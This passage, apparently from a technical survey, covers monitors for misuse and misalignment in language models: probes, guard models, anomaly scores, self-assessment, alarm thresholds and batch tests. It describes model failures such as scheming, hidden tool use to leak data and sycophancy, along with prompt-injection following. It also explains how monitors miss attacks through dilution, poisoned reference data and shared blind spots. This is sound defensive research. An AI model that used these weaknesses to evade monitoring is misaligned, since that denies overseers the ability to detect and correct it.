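The held-out probes still caught more jailbreaks than LlamaGuard, a ready-made text classifier from Meta, but fewer plain harmful requests. At a threshold of p = 0.9, the probes caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, while LlamaGuard caught 28.9% and flagged 3.0%. On plain harmful requests, the probes caught 64.7% and LlamaGuard caught 97.4%. Probes do not always fail on new data, but a near-perfect cross-validation score is little help in predicting which new data they will fail on.

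### MOOD: failures missing from the training data

An anomaly score might fill these gaps, since it does not require earlier examples of an attack. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this. Developers train commercial safety classifiers on vast collections of harmful text, so outsiders cannot easily find a failure that is new to those classifiers. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on restricted data.

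The main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The team took prompts from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and had a language model answer them with different levels of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each answer actually was. Another 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction-following were available for general training. The team excluded seven kinds of failure from both sets:

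- jailbreaks (583 conversations)
- lying about a missing tool or a failed function call (1,458)
- secretly using tools, for instance to send private data to outsiders (1,488)
- writing insecure code (1,998)
- scheming, in which the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans for a malicious long-term outcome (1,006)
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users and reinforcing their beliefs at the expense of the truth (2,203)
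- trying to control the user (1,499)

The first four sets have prompts unlike those in the training data, while the last three have familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. A language-model judge flagged few examples in the training data as excluded failures, usually less than 1%, and most of those flags were wrong. The base models' pretraining data may still have included descriptions of such failures.

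Only the jailbreak set directly concerns misuse by a user. In most of the others, the model itself behaves badly. They are useful for testing whether a supervised detector recognizes harms absent from its training data, but a misuse monitor may not need to catch all of those harms.

### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

The supervised detector in these tests is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues tried four ways of detecting conversations unlike the training data:

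1. **Ensemble:** Train five guard models and use the highest of their scores, in the hope that they disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
2. **Perplexity:** Fine-tune a language model to predict safe conversations, then measure how badly it predicts each token of a new one, averaged over the conversation.
3. **Mahalanobis distance:** Fit a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer hidden states on safe conversations, then measure the distance of a new conversation from it.
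4. **Stated uncertainty:** Ask a model trained to follow instructions how certain it is that a conversation meets a set of written principles.

For the last three, the combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_unusual(x)

A larger λ gives more weight to unfamiliarity. The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harms at a 1% false-positive rate. The combined monitor is therefore supervised. Even the Mahalanobis distance uses hidden states shaped by training on harmful examples. These hidden states worked better than those of the original pretrained model.

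The table shows detection rates for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
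| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Average detection over the seven new failures was 31.3% for the guard model alone, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both scores. Feng and colleagues' published averages are higher (38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores) because they also include the familiar harms.

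Detection of jailbreaks improved most, from 46.3% to 70.0%, which is the most encouraging result for misuse detection. The anomaly scores hardly helped with missing tools and insecure code, where the best combinations caught 2.7% and 1.8%, compared with 1% for a monitor that flagged conversations at random.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its five members mostly made the same mistakes. Perplexity did well on sycophancy, where much of the response is unusual flattery, but badly on lies about function calls. These lies may take up only a few words in a long conversation, so averaging over all the tokens hides them.

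For the Mahalanobis distance, the team plotted the hidden states of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5-32B. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance produced the largest relative gains on test sets far from this line, such as insecure code. However, relative gains can be misleading when the guard model's performance without the distance is near zero. For Gemma, adding the distance improved performance by only 1.8 percentage points on insecure code, compared with 18.4 on jailbreaks.

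In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and an anomaly score also did at least as well on average as a 32-billion-parameter guard model without the score.

### The price in false alarms

The team also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the data used to fit the detectors, and kept the thresholds the same. In this table, average detection is taken over all eight harmful test sets.

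| Monitor | Average detection | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged nearly every safe conversation in Swahili. Adding just 20 safe Swahili examples to its fitting data removed most of these false alarms without reducing average detection, but the remaining false-alarm rate of 7.6% is far above the 1% budget.

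Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic can produce as many false alarms as a strict limit allows. If 1% of benign conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the overall false-positive rate with the Mahalanobis distance would rise from 1% to about 2%. An operator who could accept that many false alarms might instead lower the guard model's threshold. To decide whether the anomaly score is worth adding, the operator should compare the two monitors at the same total false-positive rate, with unfamiliar benign traffic included.

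Another option is to train on more varied harmful examples. Feng and colleagues trained some guard models with one extra failure type each, and others with six of the seven types. If variety itself helped, a model trained on six types should catch more examples of the seventh than the separately trained models combined. This happened for hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference for most of the other types. Training on more kinds of harm helps, but it does not reliably prepare a classifier for kinds it hasn't seen.

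### Probes and classifiers in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind had similar problems when developing probes for Gemini. Simple averaging failed on long prompts. They also tested conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and attackers who adapted to the monitor. Handling these other changes required more varied training data as well as better ways of combining tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a prompted language model that examines only a small part of the traffic gave high accuracy with little computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed such systems.

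Anthropic adopted its two-stage system to reduce the computation needed for a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. Reading both sides makes harmful answers easier to recognize. In tests by human attackers, that classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but Anthropic says it increased computation by 50%.

A developer can also make a supervised classifier more cautious by moving its boundary. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so the classifiers also block some benign requests close to the harmful ones. A wider margin can catch variations on known harms, but it causes more false alarms. It is less likely to catch a harmful request that looks nothing like the training examples, because that request may fall well outside the margin.

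### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment uses the monitored model as the classifier. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude's output then indicates whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

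The model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory (the KV cache), so it only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. This takes more compute than a linear probe but much less than sending the whole conversation to another large model.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a prompted language model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possibly harmful and 94% of those it had marked as high priority.

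These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can also make mistakes. If both miss the same harmful conversation, the 78% does not fall. The stronger classifier might also miss a conversation that self-assessment correctly flags. Self-assessment has a practical advantage over a probe because it can consider context and explain its verdict. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment improves as the models become more capable. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* similarly argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability and that more powerful models could do it better.

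O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that has just persuaded a model to cooperate may also affect its judgment of the conversation. A separate classifier can at least start without the persona or false premise that deceived the first model. O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with controls that the model's own reasoning cannot override. The 78% figure does not resolve O'Shei's objection, because a jailbreak that compromises the assessment could be rare in the test conversations and still be the one an attacker chooses.

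The wording of the instruction can also affect detection and false alarm rates. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect indirect prompt injections using four instructions. With one, the model caught 11.0% of injections and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts. With another, which cast it as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% and flagged 18.9%. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than Claude Fable 5, but the experiment shows why a prompted monitor needs to be recalibrated after its instruction is reworded.

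### Detectors that need fewer labels

*GAVEL* (2026) reduces the need for examples of each harm by breaking harmful behavior into smaller concepts, which might include making a threat or processing a payment. Detectors for these concepts read the hidden states, and an operator writes rules that combine their results. A rule for extortion could require both a threat and a demand for payment, so neither a threat in a crime novel nor an ordinary invoice would trigger it.

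The operator can add or change a rule without retraining the detectors, so it is easy to cover a new harm that combines familiar concepts. But someone still has to supply examples of each concept and recognize the new harm well enough to write a rule for it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks instead of training a detector. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that responds mostly to text about explosives, for example, could serve as a detector for that subject.

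Shone and Dunlap find useful neurons by looking at the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and an estimate of how it affects the model's output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then selects the neurons that fit a given harm. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

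Selecting neurons this way requires a description of the harm but no labelled training data. An anomaly score doesn't need a description, so it can flag a conversation that nobody thought to describe. Setting a threshold for the neurons would still require benign data from real traffic.

### Labels, cost and new harms

The detection figures in the table are based on different data and definitions of harm. The first row can be compared only with the second, which uses the same data, and the third only with the fourth. The figures in the first two rows are averages over the five larger models in Chen and colleagues' tests.

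| Detector | Harmful examples needed | Extra computation | Detection rate at a low false-positive rate | Harms missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance alone | None to fit it | Small | 47.7% at 5%, Chen and colleagues | Detects them only if they look unusual |
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples of harm | Very small | 94.3% at 5%, familiar harms, Chen and colleagues | Results vary greatly between datasets |
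| Guard model | Labelled examples of harm | A second language model | 31.3% at 1%, new failures, Feng and colleagues | Misses nearly all cases of some failures |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | Labelled examples of harm | Little beyond the guard model | 38.1% at 1%, new failures, Feng and colleagues | Detects more, but flags unfamiliar benign text |
| Self-assessment | Can work from an instruction | A short instruction and a few output tokens | 78% of another classifier's flags at 1%, Zhang and colleagues | Has exposed misuse that other methods missed |
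| GAVEL | Examples of each concept | Small detectors on hidden states | Not directly comparable | Needs a new rule, and sometimes new concepts |
| Selected neurons | None | Very small | Usually below trained classifiers, Shone and Dunlap | Needs a description of the harm |

An operator can also use one monitor to improve another. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. An operator could similarly use an anomaly score to pick out unusual conversations for a person or a stronger model to read. The harmful ones would become labelled examples for a supervised probe, and the benign ones could go into the anomaly detector's fitting data, as the 20 Swahili conversations did. The selected conversations would have to contain more new misuse than a random sample of the same size, but the score would not have to be accurate enough to block anyone.

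## Alarms over whole tasks and large volumes of traffic

To estimate what share of alarms will be correct, an operator needs to know the detection rate, the false-positive rate, how rare misuse is, and how many chances each harmless user has to set off an alarm.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40% flags 40 harmful conversations and about 10,000 benign ones. Only 0.4% of its alarms are correct, so a reviewer must read about 250 flagged conversations to find one harmful one. The 40% detection rate is close to the best average that Tehabsim and colleagues measured at a 1% false-positive budget.

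A false-positive rate of 0.1% with the same detection rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and 3.8% of all alarms would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold also catches less misuse. If the detection rate fell to 10%, only 1% of alarms would be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

correct alarms / false alarms = (harmful / benign conversations) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

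The ratio of misuse to benign conversations is about 1/10,000, and the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate is 0.4/0.01 = 40. The second ratio must reach 10,000 for half of all alarms to be correct. At a detection rate of 40%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.004%, and confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 75,000 benign conversations.

### A second check on flagged conversations

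An operator can send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate check, such as a larger classifier or the model's own self-assessment. *Agentic Security* (2026), which examines AI systems for penetration testing, shows that if the two checks make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates.

In the example, the second check receives 40 harmful conversations and about 10,000 benign ones. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones, that gives 36 correct alarms. For half of the final alarms to be correct, it can wrongly confirm only 36 of the benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.36% on conversations that the first monitor has already wrongly flagged.

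Even a perfect second check cannot recover the 60 harmful conversations that the monitor missed. To catch more of them, the operator has to lower the monitor's threshold. If the monitor then flags 80% of harmful conversations and 10% of benign ones, the second check must process 100,000 conversations instead of 10,000. If it again confirms 90% of the harmful ones, it can wrongly confirm only about 0.07% of the benign ones.

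The calculation fails if the two checks make the same mistakes. Suppose the second check repeats the monitor's verdict on 10% of flagged conversations and judges the rest independently. About 1,000 false alarms then remain, and only 3.4% of the final alarms are correct. *Agentic Security* calls two differently prompted copies of one model "one detector with extra latency" because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

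Anthropic's two-stage system combines a probe on hidden states with a separate language model that reads the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of these classifiers on jailbreak attempts. The correlation between the probe and a text classifier was lower than the correlation between two text classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. This suggests that a probe and a text classifier work better together than two text classifiers do.

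On live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. For one million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of the refusals would be correct. The final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier.

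Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model examines only those in between. This would work less well with an anomaly score, because the highest scores may belong to harmless text in a rare language.

A text classifier should be able to clear many of an anomaly detector's false alarms, because the two make mistakes for different reasons. But a classifier trained on known harms may also clear the new kind of misuse that the detector is meant to find. Feng and colleagues' guard model flagged none of the insecure-code conversations, so as a second check it would have cleared every one that an anomaly score had flagged. Unfamiliar misuse needs a second check with broader judgment, which may have to be a person.

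### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

What one alarm covers, the alarm unit, may be larger than what the monitor scores. If a monitor scores every message, a harmless conversation of ten messages has ten chances to set it off. With a false-positive rate p per message and n independent chances, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 10 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With 20 checks, it is 64.2%. Even at a rate of 0.1% per message, about 63% of harmless users who each send 1,000 messages would be flagged at least once.

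The chances are rarely independent, because messages in one conversation share a language, a subject and a writer. Without assuming independence, the probability for the whole conversation lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. It equals p if the false alarms always occur together, and np if no two ever do (as long as np is at most 1). Ten chances at 5% give a rate anywhere from 5% to 50%.

A hundred harmless conversations of ten messages each produce about 50 false alarms, whether or not the alarms are independent. Independent alarms affect about 40 of the conversations, but if every message in a conversation is flagged whenever one is, all 50 alarms fall in five conversations. An anomaly score is probably closer to the second pattern, since a user who writes in Faroese does so in every message. The monitor then flags fewer people, but it flags each of them repeatedly.

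As with dependent calibration messages, the solution is to set the threshold from the highest score in each benign conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for monitors that check a response or conversation as it develops. They count a safe sequence as a false alarm if it triggers the monitor at any step, and choose one threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within the budget.

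They tested it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The text classifier Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but the monitors caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, where the classifier had been fine-tuned on similar examples, the monitors caught nearly all.

Monitors that score every token have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raise false alarms when chemical or biological terms appear in harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd token is less likely to block a response.

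### Gao's audit of four alarm policies

Gao tested how well high AUROCs translate into usable alarms once the alarm unit and the threshold are fixed. The audit covers four settings:

- **Models Under Pressure:** whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. The unit is one input.
- **LASR:** whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything. The unit is one request.
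- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The unit is a case, consisting of ten attempts at the same task.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent will fail a task in a web application for managing customers, predicted before each action. The unit is a task template.

None of these is a direct test of misuse by users, and all the monitors are supervised. One monitor uses information visible outside the model, such as the words of the prompt and, in three settings, another model's forecasts. A second uses a probe on hidden states, and a third uses both.

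Gao set every threshold on calibration data, using the order-statistic bound at 95% confidence, and fixed it before scoring the test data. Each pair of figures in the table is the realized false-positive rate followed by the detection rate.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, visible information | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
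| Models Under Pressure, hidden states | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR, visible information | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| LASR, hidden states | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| LASR, both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, visible information | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
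| AgentDojo, hidden state of last token | 0.803 | 0.0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 0.0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, average hidden state | 0.922 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, hidden states | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Hidden states were clearly useful in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to the visible information raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was similar on the 762 that did not. But no monitor in any setting reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both budgets.

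At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instruction at least once. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to limit false alarms over all the safe attempts in a case and so must be stricter. The threshold was also higher than it needed to be on the test data, since it flagged none of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the test as having insufficient support.

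By contrast, the other AgentDojo monitors exceeded the 10% budget. They flagged 18.7% or 20.0% of the cases with a safe attempt, probably because the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

Detection also depends on the number of attempts in a case. When Gao recalibrated the monitor of visible information for a single attempt, it caught 35.7% of positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. These rates come from 14 and 38 positive cases, respectively, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

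A monitor's false-positive rate can be acceptable on average but much higher for one group of tasks. At the 5% budget, the monitor of visible information raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

ST-WebAgentBench has no thresholds because its 23 independent calibration units were too few to set any. Its 173 completed test runs contained 2,237 points at which the monitor could have raised an alarm, about 13 per run, but repeated scores on the same tasks do not add independent units.

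Gao also trained a LASR probe to rank well specifically at false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell. This finding is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The lessons about thresholds apply equally to one-class scores, because repeated chances to raise an alarm, too few independent calibration units and changes in traffic affect the false-alarm rate of any score. The detection rates do not carry over, because Gao's probes were trained on labelled examples of what they had to detect. Training for low false-positive rates also requires such examples, so it cannot be applied directly to one-class scores.

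### Testing a whole batch of prompts

An attacker may try hundreds of variations on a jailbreak, none of them unusual enough to raise an alarm on its own. A batch monitor uses a two-sample test to check whether a collection of prompts could have come from the same distribution as attack-free traffic.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a two-sample test to compare a batch of a model's hidden states with an attack-free reference set. The test needs no examples of attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features in which the batch differs from the reference set. These features showed that jailbreaks that wrap the request in other text lie in a direction nearly perpendicular to those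 that state it directly.

To calibrate a test of this kind, the developer has to find out how large a difference arises by chance. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe the procedure for a similar adaptive test:

1. Draw many attack-free batches of the same size as the batch to be tested.
2. For each one, train a small model to find regions where it contains more or fewer points than the reference set would predict. Record a statistic t that measures how strong these differences are.
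3. Train the same kind of model on the new batch and compute its t.
4. Compute a p-value from the rank of this t among those of the attack-free batches, much as a conformal p-value ranks a single prompt.

Step 2 is necessary because a flexible model finds some difference between any two finite samples. Grosso and colleagues used 300 attack-free batches, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/301, or about 0.3%. The p-value applies to the whole batch, so with an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, about one in 20 attack-free batches raises an alarm.

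### Attacks diluted by benign prompts

The ICML abstract describes dilution by benign traffic as a central difficulty but gives no detection rates for particular shares of attacks. A simple calculation shows how dilution weakens a batch test. Suppose attack prompts score one standard deviation higher than benign ones on average and make up a share ρ of a batch of N prompts. The attacks raise the batch's average score by ρ standard deviations, while random variation shifts it by about 1/√N standard deviations. The signal is therefore about ρ√N times as large as the noise.

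With 5% attacks, a batch of 100 gives a ratio of 0.5, which is undetectable, and a batch of 10,000 gives a ratio of 5, which is very clear. If the share of attacks halves, the batch must be four times as large to give the same ratio. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a ratio of 3 would require a batch of 900 million.

An adaptive test can do much better if the attacks resemble each other. If a small region of hidden-state space normally contains four prompts in a million and now contains 104, the excess is obvious, even though the overall average has barely changed. Grosso and colleagues' test looks for such local excesses. In one experiment, which used text embeddings instead of hidden states, they mixed lines written by a language model into batches of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected nearly every batch in which 5% of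 the lines were model-written, at least five times the detection rate of the other tests they tried.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured dilution for another kind of misuse, in which an attacker sends a service many queries in order to train a copy of its model. Their detector also uses text embeddings. Its score is the maximum mean discrepancy:

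average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them

This is about zero if both sets come from the same distribution. With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector had these results:

| Share of attack queries | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector flagged larger batches far more often. In a smaller comparison with 5% attack queries, it flagged 1.2% of batches of 100 queries and 74.4% of batches of 1,500.

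The threshold was the 95th percentile of benign comparisons, so the false-positive rate should have been about 5%, but it was 0.3%. This is probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 reference samples, while each calibration score came from a single comparison and so varied more. Calibrating with the same averaging would probably lower the threshold and catch more diluted attacks.

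Attacks in the reference data can ruin this kind of test. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of the reference queries with attack queries, the detection rate for batches with 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean batches and only 0.3% of batches with 5% attacks, because the reference data then contained the same mixture as the attacked traffic and clean traffic looked unusual. An attacker could cause this by starting slowly while the operator is still collecting reference data.

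### From a batch alarm to a user

A batch alarm indicates that the traffic as a whole has changed but doesn't identify who changed it. If 5% of the prompts in a flagged batch are attacks, blocking the whole batch would block 19 harmless prompts for each attack.

A change in traffic may not come from an attack, since a new product feature or the start of exam season could also change what people ask. In the ICML study, the division between wrapped and direct prompts also appeared in benign data, so a rise in harmless prompts with elaborate instructions might resemble one of the jailbreak groups.

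The features that an adaptive test finds can narrow the search. In the Dante experiment, they led to lines with the same invented opening phrase. In another experiment, Grosso and colleagues mixed pictures of striped textures into ordinary photographs. A cut-off on the individual scores selected 92.5% of the textures and 1.1% of the photographs. If textures made up 1% of a batch, slightly less than half of the selected pictures would be textures. The p-value for the batch does not guarantee that any particular selection is correct, so an operator would still have to check each prompt before acting against its author.

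An operator could instead test each account's prompts as a separate batch, so that every alarm points to one user. Liu and colleagues' detector flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries, but most users would take a long time to send the 1,500 messages needed for a batch. Testing many accounts also produces more false alarms. At the measured rate of 0.3%, one round of tests on 100,000 harmless accounts would flag about 300.
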